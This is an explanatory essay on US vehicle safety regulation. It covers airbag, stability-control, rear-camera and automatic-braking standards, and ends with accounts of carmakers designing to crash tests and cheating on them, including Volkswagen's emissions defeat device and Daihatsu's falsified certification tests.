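An unbelted adult might punch through a softer bag and hit the steering wheel or dashboard. NHTSA had predicted that deaths among unbelted front passengers could rise by 2 to 16 percent. Kahane found that they fell by 7 percent, while deaths among unbelted drivers rose by 5 percent, but neither result was statistically significant. For all drivers together, the estimate was no change, with bounds of a 5 percent reduction and a 4 percent increase. The redesign clearly saved children without a large increase in adult deaths, but it may have caused an increase among unbelted drivers that was too small to detect in the data.

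### More dummies and a lower speed

In 1998 Congress told NHTSA to use "means that include advanced air bags" to better protect people of different sizes, belted and unbelted, while minimizing the danger from airbags. The agency issued the resulting rule in May 2000, and carmakers phased it in between September 2003 and September 2006.

The rule named a type of device but gave carmakers several ways to make it safe. A passenger airbag could switch itself off when a sensor detected a child, usually by weight or by the pattern of pressure on the seat. It could inflate gently enough not to injure a child, or it could track a person's movement and stay off if they came too close. As of August 2006, no car used the tracking option.

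The tests changed more than the device did. NHTSA added dummies of a small woman and of children aged one, three and six. To check whether an airbag switches off, the laboratory places child dummies on the passenger seat, some in child seats and others sitting, kneeling, standing or lying down without one. To check whether an airbag inflates gently enough, it puts an unbelted child dummy against the dashboard, or the small-woman dummy against the steering wheel, and fires the airbag. NHTSA also proposed letting manufacturers test their sensors with real children, with the airbag disabled.

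A new offset crash test at up to 25 mph addressed another fault, airbags that fire too late. When a car crumples slowly, the sensor can be delayed, so the airbag fires after the driver has moved towards it. The test uses the small female dummy because small people sit closest to the airbag and have the least time before they reach it.

The rule also replaced the sled test with a barrier test, and groups disagreed over the test speed for unbelted adults. Public Citizen, Consumers Union and other safety groups wanted to return to 30 mph. They argued that half of deaths in frontal crashes occurred at velocity changes above 30 mph, and that almost all cars with weaker airbags had passed at that speed in NHTSA's own tests. They also argued that a lower speed would give carmakers less reason to develop advanced airbags. Carmakers, airbag suppliers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and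 the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph. They feared that a 30 mph test would bring back violent airbags, especially because each car now had to protect both a small woman and an average man.

NHTSA chose 25 mph as an interim limit. A car at that speed has about 30 percent less energy than one at 30 mph. The agency conceded that makers might weaken their bags further and that unbelted adults might then lose protection, though it thought this unlikely. It accepted that uncertainty rather than put more children and small women at risk. Unbelted people made up 72 percent of those airbags had saved by then, so the groups asking for 30 mph were defending most of the airbags' benefit.

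Kahane's results give some support to NHTSA's choice, since makers had not given up much protection when the sled test allowed them to. But those results cover only the sled-certified bags of the late 1990s, so they don't show how a 25 mph barrier test affected later designs. NHTSA also raised the test speed for belted average-sized men to 35 mph, phased in from September 2007, which protects the growing majority who wear belts.

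By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child's death from an airbag in a vehicle of the 2004 model year or later. It had confirmed that airbags killed two drivers and one adult passenger in these vehicles. The advanced airbags were only part of the reason for the low count, because the vehicles had been on the road for only a few years and most young children now rode in the back. NHTSA stopped publishing regular counts because so few deaths were occurring.

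### How tests go out of date

Moving children to the back seat put more of them behind front seats, whose legal strength requirements have barely changed since the 1960s. When a car is hit from behind, the people in front are pressed backwards into their seats, and if a seat collapses, its occupant can strike whoever is behind. Standard 207, which governs seat strength, tests the seat back by pulling it slowly rearwards until the turning force at the hip reaches 373 newton-meters. The test involves no collision and no dummy. On rough assumptions, an upper body weighing 40 kg, centered 30 cm above the hip, would exert that force at an acceleration of little more than 3 g.

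Congress has told NHTSA to consider updating the seat-back standard. The agency published an advance notice, an early request for comments, in July 2024. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025), it had made no further public progress. A seat that meets the old test is legal no matter how it performs in a crash.

Until the 2000 rule took effect, no dummy in the frontal crash test represented a woman of any size. The small female dummy partly filled that gap, but Standard 208 still has no dummy of an average woman, and the small one is largely a scaled-down male dummy. It can show whether an airbag is dangerous to a short person who sits close to the wheel, but it is less able to show how a woman's neck, chest or pelvis responds to a crash.

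In November 2025 the Department of Transportation published the design of a more advanced small female dummy, the THOR-05F, based on women's bodies. Before cars must pass tests with it, NHTSA has to adopt the dummy in its regulations, set injury limits for it and write it into Standard 208. The agency has reason to be careful, because it lost the 1972 airbag case over a dummy. Meanwhile, carmakers continue to design cars around the older dummies.

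NHTSA is slow even when Congress sets a deadline. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that by 2022 the agency had finished six of the 22 rules ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six late. It has since caught up somewhat. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), which uses a broader count, lists 38 of the 57 rulemakings required by laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021 as complete, including four of the 11 required by the 2021 law. The agency attributes some of the delay to the research that rules need, and the airbag deaths show that a test can lead to deaths when it takes effect without enough research.

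In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on "vestigial" standards, which may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose but still impose costs, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Removing them could spare manufacturers pointless tests, but it would not fix tests that are too weak for a hazard that still exists, such as the one for seat backs. Strengthening those tests requires engineers, and the agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

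## Rules that require equipment and then test it

NHTSA's best-known rules of the past twenty years, covering electronic stability control, rear cameras and automatic emergency braking, each require a device and set a test it must pass. Carmakers were already fitting each device to many new cars when NHTSA required it, so the devices worked as products, but it is hard to tell how much each rule added.

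### Electronic stability control

A car spins if its rear tires lose their grip, and plows straight ahead if its front tires do, even when the driver turns the wheel. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct the difference. When a car starts to spin in a left turn, for example, the system brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right.

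Congress ordered a rule on stability control in 2005, and NHTSA issued Standard 126 in April 2007, only seven months after proposing it. The standard defines a stability control system by its functions. A computer must be able to brake each wheel separately, measure how fast the car is rotating, estimate how far it is sliding sideways, monitor the driver's steering and cut engine power if necessary. The system must limit both kinds of skid and work at all but very low speeds. Mashaw and Harfst trace this definition to a Society of Automotive Engineers document.

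A machine steers the car in the test because a human driver could not repeat the maneuver exactly. Engineers first find the steering angle that produces a mild sideways acceleration of 0.3 g at 50 mph. Then, with the car coasting at 50 mph, the machine swings the wheel one way and back the other, pauses for half a second at the far side, and straightens it, like a driver who swerves around an obstacle and returns to the lane. It repeats this with larger and larger swings, up to 6.5 times the first angle or 270 degrees, whichever is greater. One second after the steering ends, the car's rotation must have slowed to at most 35 percent of its peak, and three-quarters of a second later to at most 20 percent. Because a car could meet those limits by hardly responding to the steering, the larger swings must also move it at least 6 feet sideways within 1.07 seconds (5 feet for the heaviest vehicles).

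NHTSA thought it needed both the definition and the test. Without the definition, a maker might have tuned the tires and suspension to get through this one maneuver instead of installing a computer. The maneuver also provokes a spin but not plowing, a kind of skid for which NHTSA had no satisfactory test, so only the definition covers plowing. A maker could have sold a system that performed every listed function poorly if the rule had no test.

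Neither part required much of the industry. NHTSA based the test on the performance of systems in 2006 models, and 98 percent of existing systems met its technical requirements. The agency estimated that compliance would cost an average of $58 a vehicle.

The device proved to be one of the most effective safety devices since the seat belt. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated in 2010 that it cut a vehicle's risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half and of any fatal crash by about a third. NHTSA had forecast that it would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year once every light vehicle had it.

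It is less clear how many of those lives the rule itself saved. Carmakers had put stability control on 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by the 2011 model year. NHTSA credited its rule with the remaining 29 percentage points, and so with preventing 1,547 to 2,534 deaths a year. Mashaw and Harfst object that this figure assumes carmakers would never have gone beyond 71 percent on their own. Ford had already announced that it would equip all its vehicles, and any company that left out a cheap device its competitors were fitting would have risked lawsuits. By extending the trend, they estimate that the industry would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without a rule.

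Their trend line allows a rough estimate of how many lives the rule saved. If adoption had risen in a straight line through 29 percent in 2006 and 71 percent in 2011, it would have reached 100 percent by the 2015 model year. The rule required 55 percent in 2009, 75 percent in 2010, 95 percent in 2011 and essentially every vehicle after that. The yearly gaps between the two schedules add up to about three-quarters of one model year's vehicles. Over its lifetime, one model year prevents about as many deaths as a fully equipped fleet prevents in a single year. On these assumptions, the rule saved roughly 4,000 to 7,000 lives. That is a very good return on $58 a vehicle, but it is a one-time gain, equal to less than three years of the annual benefit NHTSA claimed.

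### The view behind the car

Cameron Gulbransen was two years old when his father ran over him with an SUV while backing into the driveway. The law named after Cameron, which President George W. Bush signed in February 2008, required the government to expand what drivers can see behind them. It left the choice of equipment open, allowing "additional mirrors, sensors, cameras, or other technology", as quoted in NHTSA's research report.

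NHTSA tested the alternatives and concluded that only cameras would prevent many of these crashes. Parking sensors did poorly because, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011), drivers who heard a warning were unlikely to pause more than briefly unless they also saw an image of what the sensor had detected.

The 2014 rule, an amendment to Standard 111, requires a "rearview image" of a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle. A laboratory checks this by standing seven cylinders, each about as tall as a toddler, around the edges of the zone and photographing what the driver sees. The image must appear within two seconds of the driver shifting into reverse and must show the cylinders large enough to recognize. The word "camera" is not in the requirement, but makers had no other practical way to meet it. NHTSA even applied the rule to low-speed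 vehicles, which resemble golf carts, whether or not they have a significant blind zone. A pure performance standard would have let a vehicle with a clear view to the rear pass without a screen.

Congress wanted a final rule within three years. NHTSA proposed one in December 2010 and planned for every new vehicle to comply by September 2014. The Department of Transportation postponed the final rule several times, and in 2013 Cameron's father joined safety groups in suing to make the department issue it. The final rule gave automakers until May 2018 to comply, more than ten years after the law passed.

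NHTSA's 2026 evaluation estimated that rearview cameras prevent 65.2 percent of crashes in which a backing vehicle hits a pedestrian, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New Study from NHTSA on Rearview Image Requirements* (2026). The group, an alliance of consumer organizations and insurers, campaigned for the rule requiring them, but the estimate is NHTSA's. NHTSA also found that light trucks and vans had higher odds of these crashes than cars.

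Drucker and other surgeons found an even larger change among children under five. Deaths from backing vehicles fell 78 percent after the 2018 mandate, HealthDay's *Backup Cameras Save Kids' Lives, Study Says* reports, and the share of injuries that were severe fell by almost half, according to Kids and Car Safety's *Backup camera mandate linked to sharp drop in child backover deaths*. Drucker describes the result as an association, and the cameras probably did not cause all of the decline. Many cars still have no camera, so if a camera prevents about 65 percent of these crashes, deaths should have fallen by less than 65 percent. Cameras may protect small children better than they protect other pedestrians, which could explain part of the gap. But parents may also have become more careful, and the death count came from publicly reported cases, which can rise or fall with press attention.

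The rule is not responsible for the whole effect of the cameras either, because about 70 percent of new vehicles already had them before the requirement, while they were part of NHTSA's safety ratings. The figure for stability control was about the same. NHTSA treats these figures as evidence that voluntary adoption leaves some vehicles unequipped. But adoption of both devices was still rising when the rules came in, so it might have passed 70 percent without them.

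Once the law requires a backup camera image, a blank screen puts the car out of compliance and the maker has to recall it. Owners do not get that protection when makers install cameras voluntarily. Carscoops' *Backup Cameras Have Triggered 21 Million Recalls* (2026) gives an idea of how often the recall duty has applied, and according to its headline, the camera itself is not at fault.

### Automatic brakes by agreement

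Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver presses the brake pedal too lightly. In March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers, with more than 99 percent of the US market, had promised to make the system standard.

The automakers' commitment on automatic braking set a low standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached a stationary target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph could therefore count as equipped. The commitment did not require systems to detect pedestrians.

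But the companies quickly kept their word. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic emergency brakes. In December 2026 IIHS reported that makers had met the last target, for heavy pickups and vans, after Stellantis fitted the system to all of its vehicles in that class. IIHS, which helped broker the agreement, also points out that a maker could have left many of its heavy vehicles without the brakes as long as 95 percent of its whole range had them. The companies made little use of this loophole.

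NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites IIHS estimates that cars with automatic emergency braking have 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and that systems that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. Many systems on sale performed much better than the agreement required, partly because IIHS kept making its own published tests harder.

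NHTSA nonetheless decided that it needed a rule. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019, and the great majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, which the agreement did not cover. Crashes also killed 6,272 pedestrians that year, 77 percent of them in the dark. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, puts pedestrian and cyclist deaths at about 9,200 in 2024, up about 65 percent since 2010. Buyers have less reason to pay to protect strangers than to protect themselves, so NHTSA doubted that pedestrian braking would spread through the market as fast as the basic kind had.

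### The no-contact rule

The 2021 infrastructure law ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking and set minimum performance standards for it. Standard 127, which the agency issued in May 2024, requires far more than the voluntary agreement did.

| | 2016 agreement | Standard 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new vehicles | 95% of each maker's | All |
| Highest test speed, car ahead | 25 mph | 62 mph |
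| Result required | Slow by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact, in daylight and darkness |
| Deadline for large makers | 2023, or 2026 for heavier vehicles | 2029 (NHTSA proposes 2031) |

A car at 62 mph has about six times the energy of one at 25 mph, and the brakes have to absorb all of it before the car reaches the target. In one test, the car follows another at 50 mph, possibly as little as 12 meters behind, and the leading car brakes. The following car covers 12 meters in just over half a second. Test speeds go up to 62 mph when the driver also brakes, but not hard enough, and up to 50 mph when the driver doesn't brake.

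The equipment requirement covers higher speeds than the tests do. The system must operate at up to 90 mph behind another vehicle and up to 45 mph when a pedestrian is ahead, but no laboratory measures how well it works above the test speeds. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define "operate" and to define the "imminent" collision that should trigger the brakes. NHTSA (2024) declined, replying that the definition of the system already explained "operate" and that "imminent" had its plain meaning. The 1972 airbag decision helps explain why the companies asked, since a requirement that nobody measures is hard to call objective. However, the alternative was to let carmakers switch off automatic braking just above the highest test speed.

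An automatic braking system that brakes readily will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and a sudden stop on a highway can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. Standard 127 therefore includes two false-activation tests, in which the car must drive over a steel plate and between parked cars without braking sharply. These tests cover only two of the many harmless situations a car encounters. The rule also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, so drivers tired of false alarms cannot disable it as owners disabled the seat-belt interlock.

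Carmakers objected mainly to the words "no contact". They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph, or to let a car pass if it avoided the target in, say, five runs out of seven. NHTSA rejected both requests. No sensor is perfect, and even a system that avoided contact in 99 runs out of 100 would hit the target at least once in about 40 percent of 50-run test programs. To be confident of passing, makers must build in a margin, as they did for truck brakes, and a wider margin may well mean brakes that act sooner and more often.

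No vehicle that NHTSA tested in 2020 would have met all the requirements. Among the 2023 models it tested, one avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario with a car ahead, though not on every run of the hardest scenario. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, argued that one car succeeding some of the time did not make a standard practicable. NHTSA answered that this car cost less than the average new vehicle and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. It also cited rapid progress in an IIHS test with a stationary car at 43.5 mph, in which 10 percent of 2023 models and 56 percent of 2024 models avoided the target on every run. The agency described its rule as technology-forcing and relied on the authority that the Sixth Circuit had recognized in 1972.

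The IIHS figures were good evidence of performance at 43.5 mph but weaker evidence of performance at 62 mph, where a car has twice as much kinetic energy. The Alliance had pointed out that IIHS did not test above 43.5 mph.

### The lawsuit and the delay

In November 2024 NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests, and John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called the result "a disastrous decision". The Alliance challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on January 17, 2025. Three days later a new administration froze pending regulations. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the government then asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, the Alliance did not object, and the court agreed. The paper also reports that in March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court it was preparing to give makers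 two more years.

NHTSA published its proposal to delay the automatic emergency braking mandate by two years on November 24, 2026. Large makers would have until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures for checking that a car detects faults in its own braking system. It keeps the no-contact requirement for now, but NHTSA has asked for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking, so the agency may change more than the deadline.

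Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group argues that the 2024 rule gave automakers more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The group finds the decision especially puzzling because the same department is hurrying to deploy self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

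The 90 percent figure does not support the group's case much, because it includes systems that only have to reduce the speed of a low-speed crash by 10 mph. The comparison with self-driving cars is better support, though those cars can carry far more expensive sensors than a family sedan. NHTSA's reason is plausible because the rule's requirements exceed the agreement's most at high speed and in darkness. NHTSA had also learned from the 1975 truck brakes what can happen when a rule requires a device before it is reliable.

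Waiting also allows deaths and injuries that the rule would prevent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. If that is right and no car would have met the standard early, exempting two model years would lead to about 720 more deaths over the time those cars are in use. The true number is probably smaller, because makers will keep improving their systems and some cars will come close to the standard without being required to.

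### Forcing technology or following it

In their 2017 history of NHTSA, Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency was created to force carmakers to develop new technology but learned to avoid doing so. It lost important court cases, the public revolted against the seat-belt interlock, and Congress and successive presidents withdrew their support. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing ambitious rules and turned to recalls, which judges readily upheld. When it returned to rulemaking around 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it to, it required devices that the industry was already installing, so companies had little reason to sue.

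Mashaw and Harfst draw their evidence from eight major rules from the decade after 2002. Congress had directly ordered seven of them, and the eighth was closely tied to another such law. Official estimates of the rules' combined benefits range from $11 billion to $19 billion a year, with more than half coming from stability control. Mashaw and Harfst think these figures are grossly inflated because they don't account for what carmakers would have done anyway. They suspect that American cars would have been almost the same without the rules.

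The courts' influence is unusually clear in one of the eight, Standard 226, which NHTSA issued in 2011. In practice, it requires side-curtain airbags large enough to keep people from being thrown out of the windows. The carmakers' association had objected that convertibles could not comply, citing the Sixth Circuit's concern for such cars in the 1972 airbag case. NHTSA excluded convertibles from the rule. It also reduced the speed of one impact test from 24 to 20 km/h, which spared makers some changes to existing designs.

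But these rules went beyond the industry's plans. In 2003 automakers promised better protection in side crashes, with half their vehicles complying by 2007 and all of them by 2009. Their promise covered the driver's head, and NHTSA's 2007 side-impact rule added the front passenger and the chest and abdomen. Mashaw and Harfst reply that automakers were competing to add airbags and were unlikely to have protected only the driver, which is likely but impossible to prove. Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data do not support the claim that NHTSA's rulemaking had slowed. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Coglianese was talking about the number of rules and Mashaw and Harfst care more about how ambitious the rules are.

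The harder problem for the thesis is that the agency's caution had another good explanation. The 1975 truck brake rule lost in court, but the brakes also failed on the road, and early passenger airbags killed children under a rule that no court had struck down. An agency that had learned only from those engineering failures would also have preferred mature devices. The rear-camera rule shows a different obstacle. Congress had ordered it and no court blocked it, but it still took six years because of delay within the executive branch. Mashaw and Harfst do count such political resistance as part of what changed the agency, but this makes their account so broad that few cases could contradict it.

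Standard 127 comes closest to a fair test of the thesis, because it is the kind of rule that, according to the thesis, NHTSA had given up. The agency required a result that no car it had tested could reliably achieve. The industry sued within nine months, and the government began to back away from the rule before a court had ruled. This fits the thesis well, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the agency was too optimistic about cameras at night and corrected itself after testing the 2025 models. The comments NHTSA receives on its proposal may help distinguish between the two. If manufacturers submit data showing many false stops, that would support the simpler explanation.

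Standard 127, which covers automatic emergency braking, deserves more credit for its benefits than Standard 126 did for those of stability control. Makers were already on course to put stability control in every car, and NHTSA brought the date forward by a few years. Nobody has promised brakes that avoid a pedestrian in the dark on every test run. If cars reach that level mainly because the law demands it, the rule will account for most of the lives saved. Until the deadline, it can be credited only with whatever work makers have done to prepare.

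### A device that drivers cannot yet buy

The same 2021 law also told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that prevents impaired driving. The system must monitor how a person drives and recognize impairment, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects a problem, it must prevent or limit the car's operation. It also has to work passively, which rules out the tubes that convicted drunk drivers blow into before starting their cars. Congress specified what the technology should achieve and left the engineering open, and at the time no carmaker sold a system that fully met the description.

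Technology that stops people from driving drunk has a much larger potential benefit than automatic braking, since crashes involving drunk drivers killed about 12,400 people in 2023, but it is also much harder to get right. A camera that watches the eyes cannot easily tell a drunk driver from a tired one, and a sensor that samples the cabin air has to ignore a drunk passenger. Mistakes would also be far more noticeable than a false brake light or a chime. If the system wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in a thousand, someone who made four trips a day would be stranded about every eight months. Drivers who hated the seat-belt interlock could still start their cars by buckling up, but a sober driver whom the car mistook for a drunk one would have no such remedy.

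Congress set a deadline of November 15, 2024 for the final rule. By then NHTSA had published only an advance notice, in January 2024, which asked for information about the technology and proposed no rules. The law allows up to three more years if the agency finds it cannot yet write a standard that meets the Safety Act's requirements, such as practicability. The agency must explain the delay to Congress every year. The extension runs out in November 2027, and automakers would then have two to three years to comply.

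## Designing to the test and cheating on it

Carmakers will design their systems to pass whatever test NHTSA eventually sets for detecting drunk drivers. Every performance standard relies on companies doing this, but they can do it well or badly. A carmaker can make an improvement that the test happens to measure, such as a stronger passenger compartment, which also protects people in crashes that no laboratory has staged. It can improve only what the test measures, which is usually legal but can leave people unprotected. Or it can cheat by programming the car to detect the test and perform well only until the test ends.

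### The side that nobody tested

In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the driver-side quarter of its front. This small-overlap crash misses most of the structure that normally absorbs the energy. IIHS's older test used 40 percent of the front. IIHS had found that, in cars rated good on the older test, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers. At first about 10 percent of vehicles were rated good on the new test, and 40 percent were rated poor.

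IIHS's driver-side small overlap test had no legal force, but by 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to it. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger well enough for a good rating.

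| Vehicle | Front structure looks the same on both sides | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal | 10 inches more |
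| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor | 13 inches more |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the structure into the space where people sit. In the RAV4 the passenger's door came open, and in the Rogue the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers removed. IIHS suspects that their makers used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only, a difference nobody could see without crashing the car. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

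IIHS crashed each vehicle only once on the passenger's side, so the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V may be chance. The large differences are harder to attribute to chance, and a further check suggests that the small-overlap test caused them. IIHS put the CR-V and the RAV4 through its older 40 percent test on the passenger's side, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a company selling worldwide has to protect both sides to do well in it. The small-overlap test did not require this, because only IIHS ran it and had previously run it only on the left.

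The makers had a reasonable defense. Every car has a driver but many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. Toyota said it had done this rather than wait to re-engineer both sides. The quick fix was also worth having. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Some of that difference may come from other safety advantages of good-rated vehicles, although the researchers adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver characteristics. The figure also covers all frontal crashes, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

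IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and made an acceptable or good result a condition of its highest award for 2018. In the first group, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (2017). The remaining problem was mostly airbags that let the passenger's head slip past. Comparing these midsize cars with the small SUVs doesn't show exactly how much makers had changed, because the vehicle types differ. But by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

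### How Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

The best-known case of a product that detected it was being tested involves air pollution, not crash safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that help form harmful ozone. Unlike NHTSA, the EPA must approve a model before the maker can sell it.

For the emissions test, a driver follows a published pattern of speeds in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers so that it stays in place. The main American pattern imitates city driving, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publishing every condition makes the test fair, since an independent laboratory can repeat it, but also lets a manufacturer program the car to behave differently during the test.

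Contag and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine computer's software to see how Volkswagen had done this. The computer already recorded how long the engine had been running and how far the car had gone. A car following the published test pattern has covered a known distance at each moment, so the software could check whether the car's progress matched the test. According to EPA, the software also used the car's speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn during a test on rollers.

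The software kept the pollution controls working fully while these readings matched a test. When they stopped matching, it switched to other settings, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 35 times the legal limit according to Volkswagen's plea agreement, or 40 times according to the EPA. The company's larger, 3.0-liter engines started in a clean mode and used a timer that ran for about as long as the test.

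The clean settings were inconvenient and expensive. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the law required 120,000. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, and using less of it allowed for a smaller tank, more trunk space and fewer visits to the garage.

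Volkswagen's engineers knew that using software to cheat the emissions test was illegal. In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice in January 2017, the company admitted that supervisors had realized around 2006 that they could not build a diesel that both met the new American limit and attracted enough buyers. One engineer warned colleagues that the software existed purely to beat the test and that they could not use it as it was. When others objected that fall, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

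Volkswagen's cheating went undetected until researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that had heard that European diesels polluted far more in traffic than in the laboratory. On ordinary roads the cars did not follow the test's published driving pattern, so the software left the emission controls turned down. A BMW diesel in the same study met its limits, which showed that a maker could comply. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after EPA and California demanded an explanation.

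About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including some 584,000 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016). In June 2016, Volkswagen agreed to a $14.7 billion settlement over its 2.0-liter cars. That comes to almost $30,000 for each of about 499,000 cars, more than the $26,665 list price of a new diesel Jetta. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

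EPA had already seen a very similar trick in diesel truck engines, and it sued the leading makers in 1998. The laboratory test for these engines averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after a truck had been on the open road for a while, the engine's computer adjusted the fuel to save money and improve response, which raised emissions. The makers denied that they had installed defeat devices, the legal term for features that weaken pollution controls outside the test, but settled for $83 million. The trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

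### Daihatsu's airbags

Carmakers have cheated on safety tests too. Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars that Toyota owns, admitted in spring 2023 that it had falsified side-impact tests. It appointed outside lawyers and a vehicle expert to investigate, and they reported their findings that December. The Daihatsu Independent Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), a summary of the investigation, lists 174 further improper acts, the oldest from 1989, which became more common after 2014. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports 64 affected models, including cars that Daihatsu built for other brands.

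Daihatsu employees altered the test car or the record of the test, whereas Volkswagen's cars were programmed to recognize when they were being tested. Japan's transport ministry approves each type of car before sale, based on some tests that an examiner attends and others that the maker runs alone and reports. In a side-impact test, sensors should detect the crash and the airbag control unit should then fire the airbags. When Daihatsu tested the Move in 2014 and the Cast in 2015, it had not finished developing the control unit, so engineers fired the airbags with a timer. The tests could then show whether the airbags cushioned a dummy, but not whether the car would have detected the crash.

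Other employees cut notches in the back of a plastic door lining so that it would break without sharp edges, or reported a result from the left side of a car as a result from the right. In 1998 an engineer replaced the real head measurements with data prepared from a rehearsal, in a test that an examiner was attending. Some of the lies had almost no benefit. In one pedestrian test, the car passed even though the speed had been too high, which made the test harder. Staff still wrote down a lower speed to avoid explaining the error.

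The committee called the people involved ordinary employees in an impossible position. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its schedules left no time for a failed test. Each crash destroyed an expensive prototype, and the company limited how many prototypes its engineers could use. Since 2013 the department that ran most of the crash tests had also written up the results and prepared the application, so nobody else checked its work. The committee found no sign that senior managers had ordered the cheating, but put the blame first on executives who had demanded speed without considering what it might lead people to do. Employees had used an internal hotline 1,968 times since 2011, yet the case came to light only after someone contacted an outside body.

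It is harder to say how dangerous the cars were. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023) gives the ministry's own count as 142 acts. Daihatsu, again relying on its own checks, reported that in 141 of them the car met the standards or matched its stated specifications. The exception concerned whether the doors of the Cast would unlock after a side crash. In January 2024 the ministry revoked its approval of three models, and government tests later found that they failed the standard on fuel leaks in rear crashes, according to MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), the report of a panel on preventing such cases.

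### The test and the people who run it

In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash argue from the two diesel cases that a performance standard can be only as effective as its test and the regulator's effort to catch evasion. A company that is free to find a cheaper way to reduce pollution is also free to find a cheaper way to pass the test, and the regulator will see the same result either way. Their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), finds that researchers had hardly examined how performance standards work in practice, although governments around the world endorse them.

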